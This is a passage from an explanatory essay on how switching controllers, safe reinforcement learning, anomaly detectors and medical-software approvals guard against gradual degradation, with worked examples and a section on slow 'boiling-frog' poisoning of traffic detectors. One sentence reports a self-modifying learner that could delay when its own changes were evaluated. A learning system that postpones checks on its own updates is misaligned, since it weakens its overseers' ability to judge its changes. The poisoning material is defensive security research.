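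A controller's second tenure therefore starts with a cost of at least *h*, its third with at least 2*h*, and its *j*th with at least (*j* − 1)*h*. But a controller can take over only when its cost is the lowest, and the lowest cost never exceeds *B*. So (*j* − 1)*h* ≤ *B*, and no controller has more than ⌊*B*/*h*⌋ + 1 tenures, where the brackets mean rounding down. For the whole list,

number of tenures ≤ *N*(⌊*B*/*h*⌋ + 1).

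With five controllers, *B* = 10 and *h* = 2, each controller has at most six tenures. That makes at most 30 tenures and 29 switches, however long the plant runs.

The supervisor often switches fewer times than the bound allows. In the two-controller example, if the cost of controller 2 levels off at 5, controller 1 runs for two seconds, controller 2 for four, controller 1 for another four, and then controller 2 permanently. The supervisor switches three times, while the bound allows five.

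If costs could fall, an idle controller's cost could drop back to its earlier level, and the controller could return any number of times. If no cost were bounded, all of them could rise together forever, as in the original two-controller example. Without the gap *h*, two costs could cross any number of times while both stayed below *B*. A very small gap is little better, since with *h* = 0.01 the same five controllers could have 5,005 tenures.

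The proof also relies on the list being finite, since with an infinite list the system could keep switching forever without using any controller twice. The bound is proportional to *N*, so capping the size of the active set directly limits oscillation here. Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov extended the method to infinite sets in *Safe Adaptive Switching Through Infinite Controller Set*, but the cost function then has to vary smoothly between neighbouring controllers.

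Alhajri and Safonov note that a large gap slows the supervisor's response and can leave it with a controller whose cost is up to *h* above the lowest. They prove that *h* can be zero if the cost rises by a definite amount as the controller moves away from the best one. In their example, this requires signals varied enough to tell the controllers apart. With *h* at zero, the choice of controller converges instead of stopping after a fixed number of switches.

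Hespanha and colleagues use a relative gap, so that the supervisor switches when the active cost reaches (1 + *h*) times the lowest. Each return of a controller then multiplies its cost instead of adding to it. If the smallest cost at the start is *b*, their bound is

number of switches ≤ 1 + *N* + *N* log(*B*/*b*)/log(1 + *h*).

With five controllers, *b* = 0.1, *B* = 10 and a gap that requires the cost to double, the limit is 39 switches. If *B* is 1,000, the limit is only 72, whereas a fixed gap of 2 would allow 2,505 tenures. A relative gap therefore suits a designer who has little idea how large *B* is. This kind of gap requires every cost to start above zero, because any multiple of zero is zero.

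### Ruling out controllers without a model

These results limit the number of switches but do not guarantee that the last controller works well, which depends on what the cost measures. If the cost measures how well a model predicts and the real plant resembles none of the models, the controller for the best-fitting model may destabilize the plant. In *Safe Adaptive Switching Control*, Stefanovic and Safonov (2008) explain this failure formally and propose judging controllers on data alone as a remedy.

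The remedy builds on unfalsified control, which Safonov and Tsao presented in a 1997 journal article, *The unfalsified control concept and learning*. The supervisor keeps a controller until measurements show that it misses its performance target, and it needs no model of the plant. This is outcome-driven retirement, an idea that was applied to the skills of language-model agents much later.

The supervisor can judge idle controllers too. Suppose a controller sets *u* = *C*(*r* − *y*), where *r* is the command, *y* the plant's output, *u* the control signal and *C* a gain. At some moment the record shows *y* = 1 and *u* = 2. A controller with a gain of 2 would have produced that signal if the command had been 2. A controller with a gain of 0.5 would have produced it if the command had been 5. In general, controller *i* would have produced the recorded signal under the hypothetical command

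*r*ᵢ = *y* + *u*/*C*ᵢ.

The plant would have received the same *u* and returned the same *y*, so the record also serves as an experiment on controller *i*, although nobody chose the command.

To turn this into a cost, let *S*(*z*) be the running total of *z*² since the start. A common choice is the largest value so far of

[*S*(*u*) + *S*(*r*ᵢ − *y*)] / [*S*(*r*ᵢ) + *α*],

where *α* is a small positive constant. The cost is high if a modest command would have led to large control signals or large errors. Because it is the largest value so far, it can never fall, as the finite-switching proof requires.

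Wang and colleagues worked out when such a cost is trustworthy. They call a cost and a list of controllers cost-detectable if, whenever switching eventually stops, the last controller's cost stays bounded exactly when the real commands and responses are consistent with a stable system. If the problem is feasible, at least one controller's cost is bounded, so switching stops and the last controller's cost is bounded too. Cost-detectability then implies that the system is stable, whatever the plant is.

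The condition restricts the controllers, because the supervisor has to run each one backwards to find its hypothetical command. If a controller is unstable when run backwards, the computed command grows without limit whatever the plant does. Because the command appears in the top and bottom of the fraction, the cost then settles near 1 and gives no information about the controller. For linear controllers and costs of this kind, Wang and colleagues prove that a stable inverse is necessary and sufficient for the condition to hold.

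A controller's cost can only rise, but the supervisor may choose that controller again when the others have become worse. Wang and colleagues state that their method never discards a controller.

### How long an unstable controller can stay

Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007), in *Unfalsified Adaptive Control*, accepted that switching eventually stops but questioned what happens before then. Their example has a plant that obeys *y*′ = *y* + *u* and two controllers, with gains of 2 and 0.5. The first controller stabilizes the plant, but with the second, the output doubles about every 1.4 seconds. When they started with the stabilizing controller and a command of sin *t*, the supervisor switched to the destabilizing one.

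The costs show why. Once the good controller has settled, the output is sin *t* − cos *t* and the control signal is 2 cos *t*. The good controller's hypothetical command is the real one, sin *t*, and its cost approaches 5. For the bad controller, the hypothetical command is sin *t* + 3 cos *t*, and the long-run value of the fraction is only 2. The recorded data show only how the bad controller would behave under this particular command, for which its output stays bounded. Almost any other command would make its output grow without bound. Dehghani and colleagues proved that a destabilizing controller's cost can stay bounded while another controller is in use, so the supervisor may have to switch to a bad controller to detect that it is destabilizing.

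With a dwell time of five seconds, the trial was brief if the plant started at rest, but much longer if it did not:

| Plant's initial state | Time under the unstable controller | Largest control signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 seconds | 4.05 |
| 2 | 10 seconds | 54.65 |
| 10 | 20 seconds | about 7,500 |
| 120 | 35 seconds | about 1.2 million |

The trend arises because a large initial state adds large numbers to the running totals in both parts of the fraction, and the unstable controller's signals have to outgrow these before the fraction rises enough to trigger a switch. Shorter dwell times did not solve the problem. With a dwell time of one second and the plant starting at rest, the supervisor switched four times and used the unstable controller for a total of seven seconds. With a dwell time of a thousandth of a second, it switched ten times.

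Cost-detectability therefore rules out keeping an unstable controller forever, but it sets no uniform limit on how long one may stay in use or how much damage it may do. Dehghani and colleagues were careful not to call this instability. They acknowledged that there may be no better method that assumes nothing about the plant, but noted that engineers usually know something about it.

In 2014, Jin, Siahaan and colleagues replied in *Improving the Transient Performance of Unfalsified Adaptive Control with Modified Hysteresis Algorithms* that the gap had been too small. They simulated the same plant, this time starting with the unstable controller. With a gap of *h* = 0.1, the supervisor returned to that controller repeatedly and the signals reached the thousands. With *h* = 1 the signals stayed in the tens, and a relative gap of 20% did about as well. This is consistent with the earlier bound.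 The good controller's cost can't exceed 5 if the plant starts at rest, so the bound allows up to 102 tenures with a gap of 0.1 but only 12 with a gap of 1.

They also tried a threshold *M*, below which the supervisor keeps the active controller even if another has a lower cost. If *M* is at least as high as the good controller's worst possible cost, the supervisor can switch at most *N* − 1 times. It rejects a controller only when that controller's cost is above *M*, and the rejection is permanent because the good controller's cost will always be lower. In the simulations, a threshold of 6 led to a single switch, while a threshold of 4, which is below the good controller's worst cost of 5, let the signals reach the hundreds. Even a threshold of 150 did better than the small gap alone, although the unstable controller stayed active longer before its one removal.

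The reply addresses the repeated switching better than the original complaint. With a gap of 1, a supervisor that starts with the good controller will still replace that controller, because the two costs differ by about 3. A large enough gap would prevent this, but choosing one requires some knowledge of how the good controller performs on the plant, and the method was supposed to work without that knowledge. *A Combined Multiple Model Adaptive Control Scheme* (Chen and Anderson, 2012) proposes a compromise in which the supervisor monitors both how well the candidate models predict and how well the active controller performs.

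### When the plant changes

The finite-switching proof assumes that one controller's cost stays bounded for the whole run. If the plant changes, there may be no such controller, because each may have failed at some time. In *Model-Free Adaptive Switching Control of Time-Varying Plants* (2013), Battistelli, Hespanha and colleagues simulated a robot arm whose moment of inertia changed 200-fold every 500 seconds. One of their two controllers stabilized the arm only at low inertia, and the other only at high inertia.

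When costs never fall, each change makes the next one harder to handle. Suppose the gap is 1, the first controller fails, and the supervisor drops it when its cost reaches 4. When the arm changes back, the second controller fails, but the supervisor can't return to the first until the second's cost reaches 5. At the next change, the first controller's cost has to reach 6. The rule was meant to prevent needless switching, but it also delays necessary switches, because the failing controller has to do more damage each time before the supervisor removes it. In the simulation, the disturbances after each change kept growing.

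A past evaluation of a controller can be misleading even when the plant hasn't changed. In another simulation, both controllers stabilized the plant but only one performed well. A burst of noise raised the better controller's cost, so the supervisor switched to the other one. When costs were permanent, the supervisor never switched back after the noise ended.

Battistelli and colleagues therefore reset every cost to zero from time to time. The supervisor calculates the ratio of the size of the recorded signals to that of the real command, and compares it with the active controller's cost, which is based on the hypothetical command. It resets the costs only if the ratio is not much larger than the active controller's cost. This prevents it from erasing evidence of an instability that does not yet show in that cost. If the plant stays constant for long enough, the condition is always met eventually.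 In the noise simulation, the supervisor went back to the better controller soon after a reset.

They prove that the system stays stable if some controller on the list suits the plant at every moment, and if the plant either changes rarely or drifts slowly. Sudden changes have to be far enough apart for the effects of the old plant to fade and for two resets to follow. One reset isn't enough, because the limit on the signals depends on the costs before and after it. Larger disturbances may require a longer interval, so a designer who can't bound the disturbances can't calculate the interval in advance. If the plant drifts, it has to do so slowly enough for the supervisor to find the next controller before the current one fails.

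Resets remove the finite-switching guarantee. With five controllers, *B* = 10 and *h* = 2, the limit of 29 switches applies to each period between resets instead of to the whole run. Battistelli and colleagues acknowledge that switching may never stop, even on a constant plant. Every reset also erases the evidence against bad controllers, so the supervisor may have to try them again to detect that they are bad. Battistelli and colleagues suggest keeping a minimum stretch of recent data through each reset. A longer stretch causes fewer needless switches but makes the supervisor slower to drop outdated evidence.

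Other designs treat old data differently. Battistelli, Mosca and Tesi, in *Dealing with plant variations in multi-model unfalsified switching control*, use models of the plant to decide when the supervisor can safely discard its records. Jin, Chang and Safonov give older data less weight in the cost and use a switching rule designed so that switching still stops. They report that this design detects a newly unstable controller sooner when the plant changes slowly or rarely.

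A relative gap limits how often the supervisor switches even with gradual forgetting. Suppose every old entry in the costs fades by 1% a second. Multiplying all the costs by *e*^(0.01*t*) cancels the fading and changes none of the supervisor's decisions, since a relative gap depends only on ratios. The rescaled costs never fall, so the bound of Hespanha and colleagues applies to them, but *B* now grows by 1% a second. With five controllers and a gap that requires the cost to double, the bound rises by one switch about every 14 seconds. The total number of switches is no longer bounded, but the average tenure over a long run is at least about 14 seconds. In the earlier example, where the state could triple after a switch, an average tenure above 1.1 seconds is enough for stability.

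## Learning systems that accept a change only when it is shown to be no worse, 1997 to the 2020s

A supervisor in switching control picks from controllers that engineers wrote in advance. A learning system creates new behaviour while it runs, so it has no fixed list, and the bound on switches no longer applies. The designer has to constrain each change instead. The system can try a change and undo it if the results are poor, or it can hold the change back until evidence shows that it is no worse than the behaviour it would replace.

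### Undoing changes that did not pay

The success-story algorithm tries changes first and judges them later. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, applied it to learners that modify their own policy, the rule that selects the next action. Before each change, the learner saves the old values on a stack, from which it can take back only the most recent entry. At each check, it works out its reward per unit time since every earlier checkpoint that still stands. If *R*(*t*) is the total reward up to time *t* and the surviving checkpoints are *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on, the rates must keep rising:

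*R*(*t*)/*t* < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₁)]/(*t* − *t*₁) < [*R*(*t*) − *R*(*t*₂)]/(*t* − *t*₂) < …

If the latest checkpoint breaks this pattern, the learner restores the policy it had at that point and checks again.

Suppose a learner makes change A at time 100, when its total reward is 10, and change B at time 200, when the total is 30. At time 300 the total is 45. The average reward per unit of time is 0.15 over the whole run, 0.175 since A and 0.15 since B. The learner keeps A, because the rate since A is higher than the rate over the whole run, and undoes B, because the rate since B is lower than the rate since A. A change that is kept can still be undone later. If the total is only 62 by time 700, the rate since A is 0.087 and the rate over the whole run is 0.089, so the learner undoes A as well. The rate since A also includes everything that later changes earned, so a change gets credit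 for making later learning faster.

In one experiment, a program searched for routes to seven goals in a maze and made the instructions in each successful route more likely in later searches. After it found the fifth goal, it favoured that route so strongly that it struggled to find the sixth. With the success-story rule, the program undid some of those changes after a long wait without reward. The rule cut the whole search from 1.82 million steps to 873,000, and left 63 changes in force at the end, compared with 996 without it. The rule also made the program less sensitive to the size of each change. With the rule, it solved all the tasks at every size Schmidhuber and colleagues tried, while without the rule it failed at many of them.

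The criterion compares different stretches of a single run, so it cannot separate the effect of a change from a change in the tasks. It can therefore keep useless changes when the tasks get easier and discard good ones when they get harder. Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledge that the method makes little sense where reward falls whatever the learner does. *Goedel Machines*, which describes a later design based on proofs, notes that the older algorithm only measures usefulness and does not necessarily favour provably optimal changes. In a second set of experiments, the policy could also influence when the next check took place, and so delay the evaluation of its own changes.

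### Guaranteed improvement, in very small steps

Undoing a bad change does not prevent the harm done while trying it. In 2002 Sham Kakade and John Langford published conservative policy iteration, a reinforcement learning method that guarantees an improvement before the system tries the new policy. In reinforcement learning, an agent aims to collect as much reward as possible. Its score *J* is its expected total reward, with each step counting *γ* times as much as the one before.

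The advantage of an action is how much better the agent does by taking it once and then returning to its current policy. An obvious way to improve is to switch everywhere to the actions with the highest advantage. But the new policy will lead the agent into situations that the old one rarely visited, where the estimates may be poor and the average advantage may be quite different. Kakade and Langford therefore mix the two policies. At each step the agent follows the proposed policy with probability *α* and the old one otherwise. In a slightly simplified form, their bound is

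*J*(new) − *J*(old) ≥ *αA*/(1 − *γ*) − 2*α*²*γε*/(1 − *γ*)²,

where *A* is the proposed policy's average advantage in the situations the old policy visits, and *ε* is the largest size its advantage reaches in any situation. The gain grows with *α* but the possible loss grows with *α*², so a small enough step always helps if *A* is positive.

The step may have to be tiny. With *γ* = 0.9, *A* = 0.1 and *ε* = 1, the right-hand side is *α* − 180*α*². It is largest when *α* is 1/360, so the agent follows the new policy about 0.3% of the time. The guaranteed gain is then 0.0014, on a scale that runs to 10 if no reward exceeds 1. If *α* is above 1/180, the bound guarantees no gain.

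John Schulman and colleagues extended the bound in 2015, in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, to any pair of policies. Let *L* be the score that the new policy would have if the agent still visited the same situations as before, and let *D* be the largest difference between the two policies in any situation, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Then

*J*(new) ≥ *L*(new) − *CD*, with *C* = 4*γε*/(1 − *γ*)²,

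where *ε* is now the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any single action. If the new policy is the same as the old one, *D* is zero and the right-hand side equals *J*(old). A policy that maximizes the right-hand side therefore scores at least *J*(old). This is a non-regression rule with zero tolerance, and the previous version is the reference.

The practical algorithm drops this guarantee. It replaces the penalty *CD* with a fixed limit on the average divergence, typically 0.01, and estimates both the divergence and the advantages from samples. With *γ* = 0.99 and *ε* = 1, *C* is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.01 gives a penalty of 396 in the bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can score above 100, so the bound no longer rules out any loss. Small steps still make training more stable, but the evidence for this is empirical. Proximal policy optimization, which Schulman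 and colleagues published in 2017 and which largely replaced the earlier method, moves further from the theory. It removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion, but sets no firm limit on the divergence.

### "No solution found"

The bounds are so cautious partly because they have to hold for every possible environment. Data from the actual environment can support larger changes. Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh took this approach in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015). Their algorithm uses one part of its records to choose a candidate policy and the rest to test it. It returns the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on the candidate's score beats a baseline, and otherwise returns "no solution found". The separate test data matter because a candidate chosen for doing well on some records will usually look too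 good on them.

A simple version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality. If *n* independent results lie between 0 and *b*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the true average is above

observed average − *b*√(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)).

Suppose the results lie between 0 and 1, the baseline is 0.60, and the new policy really averages 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.2. With *δ* at 5%, the number of test episodes largely decides whether the policy passes:

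| Test episodes | Average needed to pass | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.722 | about 0.01% |
| 400 | 0.661 | 13% |
| 600 | 0.650 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.639 | 96% |

Detecting an improvement half as large would take four times as many episodes. With only 100 episodes, the system would almost never accept a change and would meet its guarantee by keeping the baseline.

These figures assume that someone has run the new policy. Thomas and colleagues wanted to test the new policy on records of the old one, so their method weights each recorded episode by how much more likely its actions are under the new policy. If twenty actions in a row are each twice as likely, the weight is about a million. Even if no weighted result exceeds 10, the number of episodes needed rises from 600 to about 60,000. They therefore also tried approximate tests that need less data. In the unweighted example,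 a test that treats the average as normally distributed would accept the new policy about 80% of the time with 100 episodes, but the 5% limit on mistakes would be only approximate.

The 5% applies to each test, so the risk of a mistake accumulates over a series of updates. Thomas and colleagues later extended the approach to other requirements, such as fairness, under the name Seldonian algorithms. Researchers have also used separate confirmation with agents that edit themselves. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) wrote many edits and kept one after a further run on reserved tasks.

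### SafeOpt and a safe set that only grows

Sometimes there are no records of the new behaviour, and even one bad trial is unacceptable. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of electrical stimulation after a spinal cord injury, where a badly chosen setting can be painful. The paper's algorithm, SafeOpt, looks for the best setting but tries only those it has already certified as safe, meaning that the result *f*(*x*) of each is at least a threshold *h*. It starts from one or more settings known to be safe.

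A Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, gives each setting an estimate *μ* and a standard deviation *σ*, which define an interval *μ* ± *wσ*, where *w* sets the width. SafeOpt keeps only the part of each new interval that overlaps all the earlier ones for the same setting. If the first interval runs from 0.7 to 1.1 and the second from 0.8 to 1.2, it keeps 0.8 to 1.1. A third interval from 0.75 to 1.0 narrows this to 0.8 to 1.0. The lower limit ℓ never falls and the upper limit never rises, so uncertainty never increases.

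To certify new settings, SafeOpt needs a number *L* that limits how fast the result can change between neighbouring settings. A new setting *x*′ is safe if some certified setting *x* satisfies

ℓ(*x*) − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

With *h* = 0.5 and *L* = 2, a lower limit of 0.7 at one setting certifies every setting within 0.1 of it, and a lower limit of 0.8 certifies every setting within 0.15. Since the lower limit ℓ never falls, the algorithm never withdraws a certificate. At each step it considers the settings that might be the best or might let it certify others, and tries the most uncertain of them.

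Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, every trial is safe and the algorithm eventually gets close to the best setting it can reach, though it cannot reach a better region on the far side of an unsafe one. The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe, that the noise is bounded, that *L* is correct, and that the designer knows an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how large and irregular the function is relative to the model. They tested SafeOpt on data from rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 351 stimulations in 126 configurations. An ordinary optimizer soon chose configurations below the threshold, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

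Intersecting the intervals also preserves errors. Suppose a setting's true result is 0.6, but an early interval runs from 0.8 to 1.0. SafeOpt then certifies settings up to 0.15 away as safe, although the true value would justify only 0.05. A later, accurate interval from 0.55 to 0.65 doesn't overlap the early one, so their intersection is empty, and the algorithm has no rule for deciding which interval to discard. The same problem arises if the function itself changes, because SafeOpt cannot reset its intervals, whereas the supervisor in switching control could reset its costs when the plant changed.

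Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, examined how often the intervals are wrong in practice. The theoretical formula for *w* gave such wide intervals that, as far as they knew, every implementation had replaced it with a rule of thumb, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function, using a constant in one experiment and a tighter modern formula in two others:

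| How the algorithm set the width | Runs with an unsafe trial |
|---|---|
| Constant of 2 | 2,862 |
| Modern formula, norm assumed to be 2.5 | 1,338 |
| Modern formula, true norm | 0 |

The formula was supposed to keep failures below 1%, or 100 of 10,000 runs. It did so with the true norm, but when the assumed norm was too low, failures were more than thirteen times as frequent as that. Assuming a very high norm doesn't solve the problem, because the intervals become so wide that the algorithm can't certify anything new. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no way to derive a usable limit on the norm from what engineers normally know about a system. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) also concludes that algorithms of this type cannot at present ensure safety in practice while they depend on such a limit.

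Their repair removes the statistical model from the safety decision. If the last trial at *x* measured *y*, and the noise never exceeds *E*, the new algorithm certifies *x*′ when

*y* − *E* − *L* × distance(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *h*.

With *h* and *L* as before, a reading of 0.85 and a noise limit *E* of 0.05 certify every setting within 0.15. The algorithm still uses the model to choose which certified setting to try next, so a poor model can waste trials but cannot make one unsafe. The guarantee is now certain rather than probable, provided *E* and *L* are right. Engineers can judge these two numbers more easily, but one reading with more noise than *E* can still permanently certify an unsafe setting. The algorithm is also no longer proven to find the best reachable setting, although it explored well in experiments.

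Other papers have kept the model and tried to avoid guessing the norm. *PACSBO* (2024) estimates it from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and includes a proof of safety. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) instead adjusts the intervals based on their performance so far. This removes the need for a correct model, but the designer has to accept unsafe trials at some chosen rate.

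### A penalty that overshoots

SafeOpt suits problems with a few adjustable numbers. For neural networks with thousands or millions of them, researchers more often subtract a penalty for unsafe behaviour from the reward. The agent maximizes reward minus *λ* times cost, where the cost might count collisions, and after each round of training the program adjusts the penalty:

*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η*(cost − limit)).

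The penalty rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while the cost is below it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized this as integral control, in which the correction depends on the sum of past errors.

Integral control overshoots because the total keeps growing until the error is gone. Suppose that learning to earn more reward raises the cost by 10 each round and the penalty lowers it by *λ*, so a penalty of 10 would hold the cost steady. The limit is 50, *η* is 0.1, and training starts with a cost of 50 and no penalty. The cost climbs to 82 by round 5, and *λ* keeps rising until the cost is back near its limit in round 10. By then *λ* is about 20, twice the level that would hold the cost steady, so the cost continues down to 18 in round 15. Meanwhile the penalty falls almost to zero. The cost passes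 50 again in round 20, and the cycle repeats.

Never lowering *λ* would stop the cycle, but the penalty would stay at 20 and the cost would keep falling long after it was safe, and the reward would probably fall too. Stooke and colleagues instead added two terms from the standard PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller. The proportional term responds to the current excess cost, so it disappears as soon as the excess does. The derivative term responds to a rise in cost since the last round, so it can act before the cost reaches the limit.

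In the example, let *x* be the cost minus 50, and let the penalty be *K*ₚ*x* plus *K*ᵢ times the running total of *x*. If the rounds are short, *x*′ = 10 − *λ*, and differentiating once more gives

*x*″ + *K*ₚ*x*′ + *K*ᵢ*x* = 0.

The same equation describes a weight on a spring, with *K*ₚ as the friction. The ordinary penalty has *K*ₚ = 0, so nothing damps the swings. In the round-by-round version, with *K*ₚ = 0.5 and the same *K*ᵢ of 0.1, the cost peaks at about 65, falls to 53 by round 10 and then settles near 50. A real agent has some damping of its own, but often too little.

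Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The ordinary penalty produced overshoot or oscillation in most environments, and the proportional term reduced both over a wide range of settings. Raising *η* also removed the oscillation, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the robots earned less reward. In *Saute RL* (2022), however, even a heavily tuned PID method did not perform significantly differently from an ordinary penalty combined with trust-region updates. On a task with a simulated car, the average cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, while the paper's own method, which adds information about safety to what the agent observes, averaged 0.2. Damping steadies the penalty but doesn't ensure that individual episodes stay within the limit.

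Some methods adjust the safety threshold itself. Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a robot to estimate its future safety violations and avoid actions whose estimate exceeds a threshold. After each episode, the program tightens the threshold if violations exceeded a fixed budget and loosens it if they stayed below. This resembles the alarm limit that rose after every quiet week, except that here violations can also bring the threshold back down. As the robot becomes safer, its limited memory fills with safe experience and the failures drop out, so Günster and colleagues keep failures in a separate store and include some in every batch of training data so that the robot doesn't underestimate the risk.

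## Small acceptable steps that add up to a large loss: attacked detectors and updated medical software, 2006 to today

A robot that trains mostly on safe experience can underestimate risk by accident. An attacker can deliberately produce a similar effect in an anomaly detector, a program that learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when something differs too much. Because normal traffic changes, the detector has to be retrained regularly on the same traffic it is supposed to check. An attacker who sends gradually odder traffic can therefore shift the learned model until a real attack counts as normal. Security researchers call this boiling-frog poisoning, after the folk tale that a frog will stay in water that heats slowly enough.

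### Dragging a learned centre

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how far an attacker can get against one of the simplest detectors. It keeps the average **c** of *n* data points and raises an alarm if a new point lies further than a radius *r* from that centre. In one version, *n* stays fixed and each accepted point **x** shifts the centre by

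(**x** − **c**)/*n*.

The attacker can add points but cannot alter or delete anyone else's. A point outside the radius sets off the alarm, so the attacker does best to add points just inside it, in the direction of the planned attack. Each such point moves the centre by *r*/*n*. If the attacker supplies all the traffic, no other points pull the centre back, and *k* points move it by *kr*/*n*. With *n* = 1,000, a shift of five radii takes 5,000 points.

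A detector that never discards old points is much harder for an attacker to shift. Its *n* grows with every point, so each new point moves the centre less than the last, and after *k* points the shift is about ln(1 + *k*/*n*) radii. To shift the centre by *D* radii, the attacker needs about *n*(*e*ᴰ − 1) points. Starting from *n* = 1,000, a shift of five radii takes 147,000 points and a shift of ten takes 22 million. Blaine Nelson and Anthony Joseph found this exponential growth in the number of points needed in 2006. Kloft and Laskov object that a detector with such a long memory also adapts poorly to legitimate changes, which is the problem the supervisors in switching control had when their costs never fell.

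They found a better protection in the traffic the attacker does not control. Suppose the attacker supplies a fraction *ν* of the points, and the rest still scatter around the original centre. When the centre has moved by *D* radii, an attack point pushes it 1/*n* of a radius further, while an ordinary point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two balance when *ν* = (1 − *ν*)*D*, which gives

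*D* = *ν*/(1 − *ν*).

An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can shift the centre by only about a twentieth of a radius, however long the attack lasts. If the attacker controls half the traffic, the limit is one radius.

This calculation assumes that the detector learns from every ordinary point. Once the centre has moved, some ordinary points fall outside the radius and set off false alarms. If the detector discards these points, they no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a second condition, a ceiling on the false-alarm rate, and derive bounds for that case too. Their tests on real web traffic and exploits confirmed that the bounds were tight. Both conditions come from outside the learning rule, as did the noise level or boundary that engineers added to stop parameter drift in adaptive control.

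### Three weeks of 5% growth

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a more elaborate detector, using data from Abilene, a US research network. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find a few patterns that account for most of the variation in traffic, and raised an alarm when too much of a reading did not fit them. Extra traffic that varies a lot can distort these patterns so that a later flood of traffic on the same route seems to fit. The detector missed 4% of simulated attacks after training on clean data, and 24% after a week in which the attacker had added an average of 10% to the traffic along the route. When the attacker spread the added traffic over three weeks, a 5% increase from week to week was enough to let half the attacks through.

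The slow version works because each new detector learns from traffic that the previous one accepted. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies a design in which the operator retrains the detector every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever the old detector flagged. Traffic that barely passes one week becomes part of the training data for the next, and somewhat odder traffic can then pass.

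*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) compares four attacks that increased the added traffic by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. The two faster attacks greatly increased the share of attacks the detector missed within a few weeks. The slower two took many weeks but were harder to notice. Even at 15%, the detector rejected a significant amount of the added traffic only in the first weeks, and after that it was too contaminated to recognize that traffic.

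As a defence, Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the variance, which a few extreme readings can inflate, with a measure of spread based on the median. Against the faster attacks, the new detector rejected most of the added traffic within a few weeks, and its share of missed attacks peaked and then fell. Against the slower attacks, that share kept rising gradually, though it seemed to level off eventually. The traffic was simulated, with no trend from week to week, because the real Abilene data changed too much for the PCA detector to work consistently. Such stable traffic should have been easy for the PCA detector, so its failure is strong evidence against it. The stability also made the test easier for the new detector, which never had to tell poisoning apart from real growth.

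Nelson's dissertation also describes a defence for spam filters that applies a non-regression rule to training data. "Reject on negative impact" discards a message if training on it would make the filter less accurate. The rule caught every attack of a kind that could make the filter unusable with only 1% of the training messages, and it discarded about 3% of messages when there was no attack. It mostly failed against attacks designed to block one particular future email, because it can detect harm only to the kinds of message it tests on, and these attacks barely affect the filter's accuracy on those.

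Some detectors resist slow poisoning better. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) tested neural networks that monitor industrial plants, using data from a water-treatment testbed. Large attacks were impossible to hide, so the experimenters made them smaller to see whether poisoning could work at all. For three of the attacks, adding two related sensors to the model completely prevented the poisoning. A likely reason is that the sensor readings are physically related. A false tank level has to agree with the flow in and out, whereas a network attacker can add traffic freely.

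Slow change can also go unnoticed when there is no attacker. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) added gradual drift to simulated robots' observations and tested detectors that compare the observations with a learned model of the environment. In all four environments, the share of drifts detected followed an S-shaped curve, low for weak drift and high for strong drift. Changing the detector moved the curve but kept its shape. At one drift setting, the control policy of a one-legged hopping robot collapsed within 25 steps and no detector raised an alarm.

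### A 5-point tolerance used again and again

Medicine has the same problem without an adversary. A new drug that is cheaper or easier to take may be worth having even if it works no better than the old one, so researchers often test only whether it is not much worse. A non-inferiority test assumes that the new drug is worse by more than a margin *ε*, and the drug passes only if the data rule this out. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points and the new drug's success rate is an estimated 1 point lower. The drug passes if the confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to +1. If a smaller trial gives the same estimate with an interval from −6 to +4, the drug fails because a loss of more than 5 points is still plausible.

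Each test limits the loss relative to its own reference. If every accepted product becomes the reference for the next one, then *s*₁ ≥ *s*₀ − *ε*, *s*₂ ≥ *s*₁ − *ε* ≥ *s*₀ − 2*ε*, and after *n* steps

*s*ₙ ≥ *s*₀ − *nε*.

The rule allows every update to lose almost the full margin. ContaCT, a program that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed onto the market in 2018, alerts a specialist when a brain scan seems to show a blocked large vessel. In its evaluation, it had a sensitivity of 87%, meaning that it found 87% of real blockages. With a hypothetical margin of 5 percentage points, four updates could each lose slightly less than 5 points and still pass, which would bring the sensitivity down to just over 67%. With half that margin, the same loss would take eight updates.

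Statisticians call this bio-creep. Feng and colleagues consider it a greater danger for software than for drugs because a manufacturer can change software quickly and can look at earlier test results before designing the next change. They add that drug makers have sometimes changed products for financial reasons, such as to extend a patent or make it harder for competitors to compare against them.

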